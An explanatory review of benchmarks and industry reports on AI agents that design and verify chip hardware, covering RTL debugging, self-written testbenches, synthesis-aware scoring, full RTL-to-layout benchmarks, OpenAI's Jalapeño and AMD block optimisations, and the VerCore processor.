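Fixing a bug requires first tracing the failure to its source, but a test of the final patch doesn't grade that step separately. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (Seyoum and Mittur, 2026) grades it on 12 real debugging tasks from inside NVIDIA. The agent can read the RTL, testbench and simulation code, and must name the function that caused the failure. An answer counts only if it matches the engineers' answer exactly. The agent is also supposed to recommend a change, but the recommendation doesn't affect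 this grade.

The study's "harness" is the program around the model that controls its prompts, tools and stopping rules. It is unrelated to a benchmark's test harness. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote this program for a fixed model, Kimi K3, and each version had five attempts at each task. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Control program | Tasks solved at least once | Finished attempts, of 60 | Correct | Finished but wrong |
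|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 12 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| Rewritten to search only for text it had seen | 9 of 12 | 58 | 20 | 38 |
| Rewritten again, with grouped searches | 10 of 12 | 60 | 21 | 39 |

The rewriting doubled the number of tasks the agent solved at least once, but added only four correct attempts in 60. Half of the original agent's finished answers were right, compared with about a third of the rewritten agents' answers. The number of wrong diagnoses more than doubled, and an engineer would have to spend time ruling out each one.

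The rewriting used the same 12 tasks as the final evaluation, so even these gains are overstated. In a related experiment, another model's score on four validation tasks rose from 0.375 to 0.725, but the old and new versions each solved two tasks when Seyoum and Mittur ran all 12.

### When one model writes both the design and its tests

Suppose a model misapplies the handshake rule by treating a value as transferred whenever valid is high, even if the receiver isn't ready. It writes a queue that discards each value after one cycle and a checker that records a value in every cycle when valid is high. The checker records every value once and in order, so the test passes with full coverage, but the queue will lose data the first time a receiver stalls.

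*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a review of design agents, warns that generated verification code may inherit its author's interpretation of the task. For illustration, if a model misreads one specification in ten, and independent tests repeat the misreading one time in ten, 1% of designs pass with that error undetected. If the model writes its own tests and repeats the misreading nine times in ten, 9% do. How often tests actually repeat the misreading is unknown.

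Misreadings of the specification are common. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analysed 306 faulty designs and distinguished errors caused by a lack of Verilog skills from those caused by misunderstanding the specification. Larger models and special training reduced the first type, but the second remained the main obstacle. A model's own simulation can catch many errors of the first type, so as models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones that their own tests can't detect.

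An error can also pass from the design to the tests. AssertLLM2 measures this in a second setting, which gives the model the specification and RTL containing five planted bugs. On some smaller designs, such as a cipher called PRESENT, seeing the faulty code helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 write assertions that caught the bugs. On larger designs, including a processor, its assertions caught far fewer bugs than when it was given the correct code. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model can follow the faulty behaviour when it conflicts with the specification.

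Writing the tests without seeing the RTL prevents this. The system in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* writes its internal testbench from the specification alone. The testbench and the RTL can still share a misreading, because a language model interprets the same ambiguous sentence when writing each.

CorrectBench, another system that Liu and colleagues describe, runs a generated testbench on many imperfect designs written by a language model and records which designs fail in which test scenarios. If nearly all of them fail the same scenario, the error is more likely to be in the testbench. This can expose a mistake in the checker unless most of the designs share it.

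Using a different model as the tester should help to the extent that models misread different things, but none of the suites above measures how often they do. The closest figure comes from the NoTB experiment described earlier, in which CVDP's official harness rejected only one of the 19 designs that four model families had agreed on.

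## Benchmarks that continue to a physical layout

RTL that passes every functional test can still be too slow or too large to use, or impossible to turn into gates. Simulation doesn't detect these problems because it runs the code as a program.

This code counts the ones in an eight-bit input `x`:

```verilog
always @(*) begin
  n = 0;  t = x;
  while (t != 0) begin
    n = n + t[0];
    t = t >> 1;
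  end
end
```

A simulator repeats the loop until `t` is zero and gets the right count. A synthesis tool has to build every pass as separate hardware, and it typically rejects this code because the number of passes depends on the input. A `for` loop that always runs eight times gives the same count and synthesizes without trouble.

Code that synthesizes can still be too slow or too large. The line `assign q = a / b;` divides two 32-bit numbers in a single simulation step. In gates, it usually becomes about 32 rows of subtractors. Each row needs the result of the one above, so the division can take many times longer than a clock cycle. An engineer would normally build one row and reuse it for 32 cycles, which saves most of the area and allows a faster clock.

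Engineers measure how well a circuit meets its timing target by its slack, the time left in a clock cycle after the slowest signal arrives. If that signal needs 11.5 nanoseconds in a 10-nanosecond cycle, the slack is −1.5 nanoseconds and the chip will not work reliably at that clock rate.

### Scoring the synthesized circuit

In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a synthesis check to two existing benchmarks. They gave 32 models five attempts at each of 202 tasks, 155 from VerilogEval and 47 from RTLLM. A design had to compile in a simulator, synthesize in Yosys with a 45-nanometre gate library, and pass the benchmark's testbench.

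Designs that cleared all three steps received a score called the Hardware Quality Index (HQI). It compares a design's area *a*, delay *d* and number of synthesis warnings *w* with those of the reference design, marked here with a star:

$$\text{cost} = 0.5\,\frac{a}{a^*} + 0.5\,\frac{d}{d^*} + 0.1\max(0,\ w - w^*), \qquad \text{HQI} = \min\left(\frac{100}{\text{cost}},\ 100\right)$$

A design that matches the reference scores 100, and one that fails any step scores zero. A design with the reference's delay but twice its area has a cost of 1.5 and scores 67. A design that matches the reference except for one extra warning scores 91.

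The formula allows a small area to make up for a long delay. A circuit half the size of the reference but 50% slower has a cost of 1 and gets full marks, though it could be too slow for a chip with a fixed clock. HQI also omits power, and it is capped at 100, so a model gets no credit for beating the reference.

To score a model, Fu and colleagues took its best attempt at each task and averaged the results, giving the most complex task 24 times the weight of the simplest. They also calculated the average for a single attempt:

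| Model | Tasks solved, weighted by complexity | HQI, best of five attempts | HQI, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.5% | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 74.7 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 62.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 39.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 22.3% | 18.1 | 9.4 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate how ready a model's designs are for hardware. Their main example is GPT-4.1, which solved 76.7% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts but had an HQI of only 62.8. They add that ranking models by pass rate alone would put GPT-4.1 above GPT-5.4.

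The paper's own results undercut both points. Elsewhere, it reports that GPT-5.4 solved over 80% of the tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-4.1 on either measure. Most of GPT-4.1's 14-point gap also comes from the weighting. GPT-4.1 solved 76.7% of the tasks when all count equally, but 66.7% when they are weighted by complexity. That leaves about four points for circuits that were larger or slower than the reference. The split is approximate because 26 tasks without a usable synthesized reference count towards the pass rate but not towards HQI.

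Ranking the 13 models with the highest HQI by weighted share of tasks solved instead moves no model by more than one place. Fu and colleagues also tried ten other sets of weights in the formula and synthesized the passing designs again for two older processes, and the rankings barely changed. A likely reason is that solutions in these suites are so short that a correct design usually resembles the reference. GPT-4.1 loses 14 points from having one attempt instead of five, far more than it loses from inefficient circuits.

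Synthesizability made even less difference. Of 32,320 attempts, 195 (0.6%) compiled in the simulator and then failed synthesis, and 57 of those came from Mistral Nemo. About 50 failed because the code lacked the outer module the task required, which is closer to a formatting mistake than a hardware one. Another 41 failed because they used constructs that have no equivalent in gates, such as the `while` loop above. For exercises of this size, a simulation score is a good stand-in for a score that includes synthesis.

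Larger designs offer more choices, and good choices can make a large difference. In one pilot task in *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to raise the clock rate of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. OpenAI's Codex agent reached 181.7 MHz, compared with 99.0 MHz for the task's reference solution. The task gave full marks at 120 MHz, so the score did not reflect most of the gain. *AIChipBench* has a separate track for improving power, performance and area (PPA).

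### The checks between RTL and a finished layout

The end product of chip design is a file, usually in a format called GDS, that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. Before tape-out, the file goes through a last set of checks called sign-off. Zhou and colleagues require a design to pass seven checks, some of which belong to earlier stages:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Simulation of the RTL | Wrong behaviour |
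| Formal equivalence checking | Gates that compute something different from the RTL |
| Simulation of the gates | Differences that appear only after synthesis, such as a register without a starting value |
| Static timing analysis | Paths that are too slow or too fast, found by adding up delays without simulating |
| Routing | Connections that the tool could not complete |
| Design-rule check | Shapes or gaps that the factory cannot print reliably |
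| Layout versus schematic | Wires in the layout that do not match the intended circuit |

Failing any applicable check gives a score of zero. A design that passes them all loses points only for missing targets such as area, delay, power or the number of clock cycles. If $m_j$ is the measured value, $m_j^*$ the target and $w_j$ the weight, the score is

$$R = \exp\left[-\sum_j w_j \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{m_j}{m_j^*}\right)\right]$$

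With a weight of 0.5, a design that exceeds its area target by 20% but meets all its other targets scores 0.91. Unlike in HQI, a small area can't make up for missing the clock target, because the timing check rejects the design first.

Zhou and colleagues ran three existing designs through open-source layout tools, without agents, to see how long the process takes. All three layouts had no routing violations, but two missed their clock targets, one by 1.46 nanoseconds and the other by 0.04. The third, PicoRV32, met its 12-nanosecond cycle with 5.44 nanoseconds to spare. Its layout run took 18 minutes, 90% of which was spent on placement and routing.

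### CLOSER-Bench: finding the stage where an agent fails

If an agent fails to turn a specification into a layout, the final result doesn't show whether it wrote poor RTL, handled the layout tools badly, or could do both but couldn't combine them. CLOSER-Bench addresses this with three tasks based on the same design, an accelerator that filters a stream of data and reads and writes memory on its own:

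- **Task A** starts from the specification and ends with verified RTL.
- **Task B** starts from RTL that works but misses at least one physical target, and ends with a layout.
- **Task C** starts from the specification and ends with a layout.

If an agent passes A and B but fails C, the cause is probably poor coordination, such as blaming a slow path on the placement when the RTL needs another register. Zhou and colleagues plan to compare agents that do A and then B with agents that do C, on the same total budget. The smallest budget allows 40 simulations, 10 synthesis or timing runs, 3 placement-and-routing runs and four hours, and the largest allows 20 placement-and-routing runs and 24 hours. Hidden tests vary the data widths, stalls, operating conditions and starting floorplan.

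They also plan to score progress along the way. If $r^*(c)$ is the best score an agent has reached after spending $c$ of a budget $B$, the measure is

$$\text{AUC}_B = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r^*(c)\,dc$$

An agent that jumps from zero to a final score of 0.9 after a tenth of the budget gets 0.81, while one that makes the same jump after nine tenths gets 0.09. This scoring favours agents that find a usable design early, which matters when each layout run takes a lot of time or compute.

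The main comparison has not yet taken place. When the paper appeared, the accelerator's layout had reached only the first stage of routing, so CLOSER-Bench cannot yet show where agents fail between specification and layout.

The evidence so far comes from ten pilot tasks. The most informative pair involves a circuit that converts data from a 64-bit bus to a 128-bit one. Three agents each repaired two faults in it on both of their attempts. Each agent then wrote a testbench for the circuit, and Zhou and colleagues ran it on 17 hidden faulty versions. Codex with GPT-5.6 caught all 17. An agent running a model called Big-Pickle caught one, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4 reported an error in the correct design, which scores zero. Each agent had only one attempt at the testbench, so the results are only a hint of the gap between repair and verification and don't reliably rank the agents. Both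 tasks also come before synthesis.

### An agent and commercial tools on one processor

*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) also uses PicoRV32 as its test case. The agents start from finished RTL and use commercial tools for synthesis, layout, and engineering change orders, the small late fixes that engineers make to an almost complete layout. Deng and colleagues set two timing targets and compared three agent architectures and four language models. They graded the final design, recorded how many stages each agent completed, and calculated Token ROI, which relates design quality to running time and expense.

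Adding written instructions about chip-design tools helped agents with individual steps but did not make them reliable over the whole flow. Many physical-design failures came from the interface to the tools. Engineers control these tools with scripts written in Tcl, and some commands work only in certain tool versions or modes, so an agent can choose the right next step and still fail because its command belongs to another version.

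Agents that reached the same design stage differed by up to 141 times in Token ROI. A team that compares agents only by the stage they reach could therefore choose one that costs far more for the same result.

The study covers one small processor, so it can't show how completion rates change with design size. The interface errors are probably the easiest part to fix, since a company can write a tested wrapper for the few hundred commands its flow uses. Deng and colleagues recommend structured interfaces, a persistent record of the design and closer control over what the agent runs.

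### IC-Atlas: one digital submission in four

Wong has published results for 24 digital and 9 analog tasks that cover the complete flow from specification to layout. An agent can change the architecture of a digital circuit, the structure and transistor sizes of an analog one, and the settings of the layout tools. Separate evaluation programs then run functional tests and physical checks on the submitted files. They measure timing and power on the finished digital layout. For analog circuits, they simulate the layout with its parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance that wires add.

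Six agents made 396 runs, and 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. These figures are consistent with two runs per agent on each task, which would mean that 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs qualified. There were only nine analog tasks, so one or two easy circuits could explain the higher analog rate.

Agents that usually pass each step can still have an overall rate of 25%. For example, a design with an 82% chance of passing each of seven independent checks would pass all of them about 25% of the time. Real checks are not independent, but moderate weaknesses still combine into a low final score over a long flow.

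Successful runs often improved a lot on the starting design by changing both the architecture and the layout. Agents failed in three main ways. They did not account for how a change at one stage would affect another, they lost working designs or gains they had already made, and they could not repair faults that the tools had diagnosed. A team could prevent much of the lost progress by keeping each version that passes and submitting the best one, as HORIZON does with accepted versions of its code. Some of the 75% of digital submissions that failed may have come from agents that had a valid design earlier in the run.

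Wong's progress measure, Optimization Trajectory Quality, adds up the best verified quality over the computing work spent, much like the measure in CLOSER-Bench, and then lowers the result if many of the agent's saved checkpoints failed their checks. An agent that keeps breaking its design while improving it therefore scores lower than one that reaches the same quality through valid versions.

### Build-A-Chip-Bench: 16.6% for the best agent

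ChipAgents and NVIDIA released Build-A-Chip-Bench in October 2026. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of analog layout, describes Build-A-Chip-Bench's tasks as running from a workload to a GDS file. An agent would thus start from the job that the chip has to do, without a finished circuit specification, and would have to make decisions that IC-Atlas makes for it.

The best agent's 16.6% still appears to be the newest public score as of early December. It is not directly comparable with the 25.0% on IC-Atlas, which is an average over six agents, so the best agent there probably scored higher than 25.0%. Wallstreetcn reports the 16.6% without the number of tasks or the conditions for a pass, so the agent may have finished one chip in six, or it may have earned partial credit without finishing any, as can happen on RTL-BenchLS's projects.

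ChipAgents sells agents that design and test chips, and has raised about $134 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*. Tolomia (2026), in *ChipAgents was raising $60 million as it expanded its partnership with Nvidia*, reported in July that ChipAgents and Nvidia were working together more closely. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, would not say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer.

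This doesn't make the low score suspect, since a vendor gains little from making the best agent look weak. It would matter more if ChipAgents later reported a much higher score for its own product. Outsiders could confirm that score only with access to the tasks and grading programs.

| Benchmark | Start | Tools | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSER-Bench | Specification, or working RTL | Open-source, 130-nanometre process | Pilot tasks only |
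| Deng and colleagues | RTL for PicoRV32 | Commercial | No reliable completion of the whole flow |
| IC-Atlas | Specification | – | 25.0% of digital and 35.2% of analog submissions qualified |
| Build-A-Chip-Bench | Workload | – | 16.6% for the best agent |

### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

Several benchmarks test parts of the flow, and their results help explain the low scores on the full flow. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) has 353 tasks in physical design, the work of turning gates into a layout. It tested 11 models and found a substantial gap between understanding the concepts and using the tools to get a result. That fits the results of Deng and colleagues, whose agents gained knowledge from written instructions but still could not finish reliably.

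A timing report, for example, lists the slowest paths as chains of gates, with names that the synthesis tool may have generated. For the chain of ten queues from the first section, the report would show one long path through gates in all ten. The agent has to recognise this path as the ready signal before it can fix the RTL. *TicTacBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can fix such problems. Its developers analysed 240 complete runs and found that some agents failed to connect the slack and critical paths in a report with the RTL, and some tried local improvements without a plan for exploring better overall designs. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned the categories, so they are a rough guide.

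Agents can also make overly drastic changes. Design Conductor, the system behind the VerCore processor, tried to fix a timing problem by deepening the pipeline when it should have looked for simpler causes, according to Tom's Hardware.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* covers the work left after the design tools have run. In its 145 tasks, an agent must either remove the remaining design-rule violations or bring a design within its power, performance and area targets. This is a fair test of late repairs, but a high score shows only that an agent can finish a nearly complete layout.

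*ASIC-Agent* (2025) introduced an early benchmark in which agents place designs inside Caravel, a ready-made template for a complete chip, and earn credit at checkpoints. Partial credit helps researchers see progress where few agents finish, but it can make a system look closer to a working chip than it is. Credit for a clean synthesis run means little if the layout later fails to meet its target clock speed. The average score therefore measures progress, while the share of tasks that passed every check shows how often a system completes a whole task.

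*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that went from a written description of a small RISC-V processor to a routed layout and physical sign-off, with no human help after the start. The agent needed 16 planning sessions and repaired errors in its own RTL. The processor met timing in all nine combinations of operating conditions that the developers analysed.

But the target was only 25 MHz, or 40 nanoseconds per cycle. The slowest path had 23.92 nanoseconds to spare, so it needed about 16 nanoseconds, and the processor could have run at roughly 62 MHz. The result shows that an agent can complete a long flow, but it is little evidence that the agent can solve timing problems, because such a loose target creates few of them.

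### What open-source tools and older processes leave out

Most academic benchmarks use open-source tools because anyone can install them and reproduce the results. CLOSER-Bench uses Yosys for synthesis, OpenROAD for placement and routing, and Sky130, the published design files for a 130-nanometre process. Leading factories introduced that generation around 2001. The 45-nanometre library in the HQI study is a research library, which no factory uses to make chips. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that open-source flows on Sky130 don't represent commercial sign-off.

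The most important difference is in the wires. On older processes, most of the delay comes from the gates, so an estimate made straight after synthesis can be close. Wires on the newest processes are so thin that their resistance can dominate, which makes such an estimate unreliable. HQI does not include wires. Its rankings also held on 130-nanometre and 350-nanometre processes, but both are older than the 45-nanometre library, so these results don't show whether the rankings would hold on a modern chip.

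Newer processes also have far more design rules, and some layers need several exposures, which limits which wires may sit next to each other. Commercial sign-off usually adds checks that CLOSER-Bench does not list, such as whether the voltage sags when many gates switch at once and whether high currents will wear out the wires over the years. Its timing analysis covers many more operating conditions and modes, and accounts for interference between neighbouring wires. Engineers also add circuitry for testing each chip after manufacture, which takes up area and can slow down paths.

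A high score on an open flow therefore leaves much of the sign-off work untested. A low score can also mislead, because commercial tools often produce faster and smaller circuits from the same RTL, and an agent that misses a target with OpenROAD might meet it with a commercial tool. Commercial tools have their own difficulties, such as the version-dependent commands in the July study.

*OpenLayout* (2026) is closer to industrial conditions. It covers several advanced processes, and many of its tasks come from scripts that engineers used for chips that were later manufactured. Three senior physical-design engineers agreed on the reference answers. One part tests single steps, including timing questions from job interviews, and the other requires an agent to run a whole layout flow. But the whole-flow tasks start from gates rather than RTL, so an agent never has to decide whether a timing problem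 calls for a change in the RTL.

PicoRV32 would be useful for comparing the two settings, since Zhou and colleagues have already taken it through the open tools and Deng and colleagues through commercial ones. Running the same agents on it with both sets of tools, at the same clock target, would show how much of a score is due to the agent and how much to the tools.

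## Whether scores predict results in real chip projects

A benchmark score predicts real results if the models that score higher also leave fewer defects, or take less of engineers' time, when a team uses them on a chip. To test that, researchers would have to score several models on a suite, use the same models on a project, and count the defects found at each later check: code review, simulation, formal proof, layout and finished silicon. None of the suites described so far, from VerilogEval to Build-A-Chip-Bench, includes results from using its models on a project. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from comparisons between suites, tasks taken from working codebases, and companies' accounts of chips that models helped to design.

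### What a direct test would take

The researchers would have to assign blocks to models at random. Otherwise, engineers would probably give the best model the hardest blocks, which would raise its defect count and make it look worse than it is. Every block would also need the same reviewers and tests, so that differences in defect counts came from the models and not from the checks.

The study would also have to be large. If a share $p_1$ of one model's blocks has the outcome being counted, and a share $p_2$ of another's, the number of blocks per model that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

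$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Blocks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block is right when first submitted | 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| Block is right when first submitted | 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| Block has a defect that reaches silicon | 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

One company could meet the requirement in the first row over a project or two. Almost no one could meet the one in the last row, so a study would have to count the defects that engineers find before tape-out instead of respins.

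Another obstacle is that even a project as fast as Jalapeño takes more than a year to reach finished silicon, so the results would describe models at least that old. Companies also tend to choose models from the top of the rankings, where scores are so close together that even a strong link between scores and defects would be hard to detect.

### Whether a ranking on one suite holds on another

A benchmark score that fails to predict results on a second benchmark is unlikely to predict results in real chip projects. In *TuRTLe*, Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) ran forty open-weight models on VeriGen, VerilogEval, RTLLM and RTL-Repo under identical settings. They left out commercial models because they could not guarantee the same conditions for them.

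Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering did best nearly everywhere, but the finer details of the ranking depended on how the task was posed. VerilogEval poses the same 156 problems both as code to complete and as specifications to implement, so the difficulty of the circuits can't explain a difference between the two. Base models, trained only to continue text, were generally better at completion, while instruct models, trained further to follow requests, were generally better at working from a specification. A team that used completion scores to choose between the base and instruct versions of a model could therefore choose the one that is worse at working from a specification.

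Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also recommend small models trained on RTL as an efficient alternative to large general ones. That advice looks weaker now that the small Verilog model CodeV-R1 has failed almost all of the round-trip tests in RTL-BenchLS. A version of CodeV-R1 was among the reasoning models that did well in TuRTLe, but TuRTLe's module-writing suites contain only short prompts of the kind such models train on, so agreement among those suites couldn't have revealed the problem.

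The New York University tests of five models on CVDP allow a rough calculation of how well a ranking survives. If $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s positions in two rankings of *m* models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings of the models are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between the single-turn problems and the agent problems, ρ is 0.9 when the models have no tools in either case, and 0.5 when they have tools for the agent problems. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from first place to third, and GPT Codex-5.3 rose from third to first. Changing the problems affected the ranking less than giving the models tools did. However, the comparison covers only five models, and the top three with tools were only about three problems apart.

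Other pairs of models also switch order depending on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved a larger weighted share of VerilogEval and RTLLM tasks than GPT-5.4 in the synthesis study by Fu and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 repaired slightly more of the real bugs in HWE-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at writing modules on RTL-BenchLS, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on whole projects. Scores seem to separate strong models from weak ones on most suites, but they don't reliably rank the top models.

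### Tasks from working codebases

Benchmarks built from production code test very different jobs, though their scores might predict real results better than those of other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 repaired 71% of the bugs in HWE-Bench, which engineers had fixed in real projects. On RealBench, whose modules also come from working designs, no model's code passed for more than 14% of the modules. The models tested on RealBench were at least a year older than GPT-5.4, had no tools in the main test, and had to write modules from scratch. The job, the tools and the age of the model affected scores at least as much as the origin of the code.

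Both suites use public code, which models may have seen. Kimi K3 is the only model whose results can be compared with results on private code. Inside ChipArc, it passed 97% of CVDP's tasks in large repositories, but it named the right cause in at most 35% of its attempts at NVIDIA's internal debugging tasks.

The drop has several causes. People planted the CVDP bugs, while NVIDIA's failures came from real work. ChipArc could also try again after each result from the official harness, but the NVIDIA agent had to give one answer per attempt. An engineer with a new failure usually lacks that feedback too, because nobody has yet written the test that would confirm the repair. The CVDP figure would have been a poor predictor of results on that kind of work.

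### OpenAI's models in Jalapeño and at AMD

The field case with the most at stake is a report that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, on circuits that its models had optimised for its own Jalapeño chip and for AMD, which makes processors and graphics chips (GPUs). 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news summary of that report, gives these results:

| Design | Reported change | Status |
|---|---|---|
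| A multiplier in Jalapeño | About 15% less cell area, and a result after one cycle instead of two | Measured after synthesis |
| An adder in Jalapeño | About 15% less area, still two cycles | Measured after synthesis |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
| Important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | Some in chips recently sent for manufacture, others planned for later versions |
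| Important blocks in AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gain in PPA | AMD validated the gains |

The models rewrote the SystemVerilog, then used Synopsys design tools to check that each block still behaved as before and to compare power, performance and area. Automatic checking is easier here because the old design serves as the reference. The adder still takes two cycles, so a formal tool can compare the old and new versions cycle by cycle. The multiplier is harder to check because its result now arrives a cycle earlier, so the check has to align the two results. The logic that receives the result may also have to change.

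AMD's own procedures add further checks. Synopsys (2026) lists the tools that AMD used on its MI455X GPU, including a formal checker, a simulator and a checker for power-saving logic. AMD also ran software workloads on emulators, machines that imitate a chip before it exists, with models of up to 20 billion gates. By comparison, the largest circuit in ChiProgramBench has 648,000 cells. Synopsys published this in July and does not connect it with OpenAI's changes, but it shows how much checking AMD normally does between an RTL edit and a tape-out.

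AMD's decision to include some of the changes in a chip sent for manufacture is stronger evidence than any score, because AMD would pay for the respin if they were faulty. However, AMD made that decision before it had finished chips to test. Jalapeño is further along, and OpenAI says that bring-up, the first round of tests on finished chips, confirmed the improvements. A working chip shows that the altered blocks function, but measuring the 13% in silicon would require a second chip with the old blocks.

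凤凰网 does not report how many proposed changes failed the checks, how many hours engineers spent reviewing the changes, or how many defects turned up afterwards. Readers would need those figures to compare this work with a benchmark. OpenAI says that the AMD work achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. That comparison relies on an estimate, since no second team worked on the same blocks without the models. The percentages also apply to blocks, not to whole chips. In August, OpenAI attributed Jalapeño's gains to designing the chip, memory, network, software and racks together, and no RTL suite tests such decisions.

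OpenAI's engineers began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, and it was already finding improvements. But GPT-4o failed the great majority of its attempts on RealBench, published the same year, so a reader who knew only that score would have expected little from it.

The two results are compatible, because optimising a block with a reliable check means trying many proposals and keeping one that passes. If each independent proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of being both correct and smaller than the original, 60 proposals have a 95% chance of including at least one success, which the tools can pick out. A low pass@1 matters much less here than in writing a new block, where there is no old version to compare against and a wrong design may look right.

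#### OpenAI's own benchmark

The same report includes a benchmark based on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open-source processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set. One task was to raise the throughput of the existing RTL, and the other was to write a processor from a specification. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across different models, tasks and token budgets. At about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on the throughput task for both processors, and on PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

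All five models scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one, the reverse of what an engineer would expect. The likely reason, according to OpenAI, is that a model starting from the specification can leave out performance counters or some of the extra instructions, so the higher score is for a simpler, less complete processor. OpenAI says that future versions of the benchmark need stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis.

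These scores appear in the same document as the AMD results, but OpenAI has not shown that the scores predict those results. Someone could test this by giving all five models the same AMD blocks and comparing how they rank with how they rank on PicoRV32 and Ibex.

### VerCore and its reproductions

VerCore is a small RISC-V processor from the startup Verkor. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their agent produced several versions in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document, with a layout that met timing at 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz that the document requested. VerCore scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test of processor speed, and they compare this score to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

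The agent checked its own work. The requirements document told it to compare VerCore with Spike, a program that simulates what a RISC-V processor should do for each instruction. Spike is a good independent reference for results, so a misread instruction would probably show up. It is less useful for checking the timing between a processor and its memory, because it doesn't model how long a real memory takes to respond. Stall bugs like the ones in the first section would appear only if the agent's own testbench delayed the memory's responses.

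Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has manufactured VerCore. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. The processor has interfaces for caches but no caches, so its CoreMark result depends on how fast the simulated memory responded. One reader doubted that it could match the Celeron in practice. Another, who says he designs chips, estimated that one or two people could design a processor this size. Verkor expects that five to ten experts would still have to guide the system to a production chip, and says the computing work grows faster than the size of the design.

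The requirements document is short, but it also includes an engineering decision, a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. Verkor found that without this limit, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches and forwarding much less efficiently. Given the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked whether its design met the target. The same agent might have produced a worse processor from a benchmark prompt of the same length that had no measurable target.

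#### A cheaper near-copy

An independent researcher has come close to repeating the result. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used the publicly available Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a single call to Claude Opus 4.6 for planning. Four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes and would have cost $9.80 at public prices. The first run produced a simple processor and the second a five-stage one like VerCore, both on a 130-nanometre process. The third moved the second design to ASAP7 unchanged and met timing at 1.50 GHz. The fourth missed a higher target, but the tools reported a maximum of 1.55 GHz for the design.

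All four designs passed 40 standard RISC-V test programs, before and after layout, but the check against an independent reference was weaker than these results suggest. For the first processor, Hsu compared the number of instructions it executed with Spike's and found the same difference, 4,991, in every test. He takes this as proof that both followed the same sequence, but two different sequences can have the same length. The test programs also check their own results, which helps. The later processors had to match the first one's sequence of instruction addresses, so they would inherit any error in it that the 40 programs missed. Hsu did not run a formal equivalence check, which he lists as a limitation.

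The designs aren't equivalent to VerCore either. Hsu's processors lack VerCore's multiplication instructions, and he didn't report a CoreMark score. The two teams may also have assumed different input arrival times within a clock cycle, so 1.55 GHz against 1.48 GHz doesn't show which design is faster. Hsu doesn't claim a better method. He presents his work as a test of access, and it is convincing as one. He used about 25 million tokens, somewhere between 400 and 4,000 times fewer than the "many tens of billions" reported for VerCore.

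Ten of Hsu's earlier runs averaged 2.8 RTL bugs each, yet all ten ended in a layout with no design-rule violations. Such figures are rare in this literature, though the count includes only bugs that a person or test found, so the number left over is unknown. The runs still show that a clean layout is weak evidence that the logic is correct.

#### Whether the agent had seen the answer

Critics have also suggested that the models behind VerCore learned from open-source RISC-V processors in their training data. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this objection "specious" but does not test it. The objection deserves a test, because public code for small RISC-V cores is plentiful, and the open layout scripts that Verkor told its agent to use come with a ready-made RISC-V configuration for ASAP7, which Hsu's agent used as a template. A team that needs a small RISC-V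 core has little reason to care whether the model remembered one, but VerCore is weak evidence that the agent could help a team that needs something new.

The second version of the system, which ran on models released in April 2026, provides better evidence. Its largest design is VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data a language model stores as it generates text. Google announced the method on March 24, 2026. The agent took about 80 hours to produce the design, which has 5,129 floating-point units and completed layout for an FPGA at 125 MHz. Floating-point adders and other parts of the design have many precedents, but Krishna and colleagues knew of no other hardware for TurboQuant.

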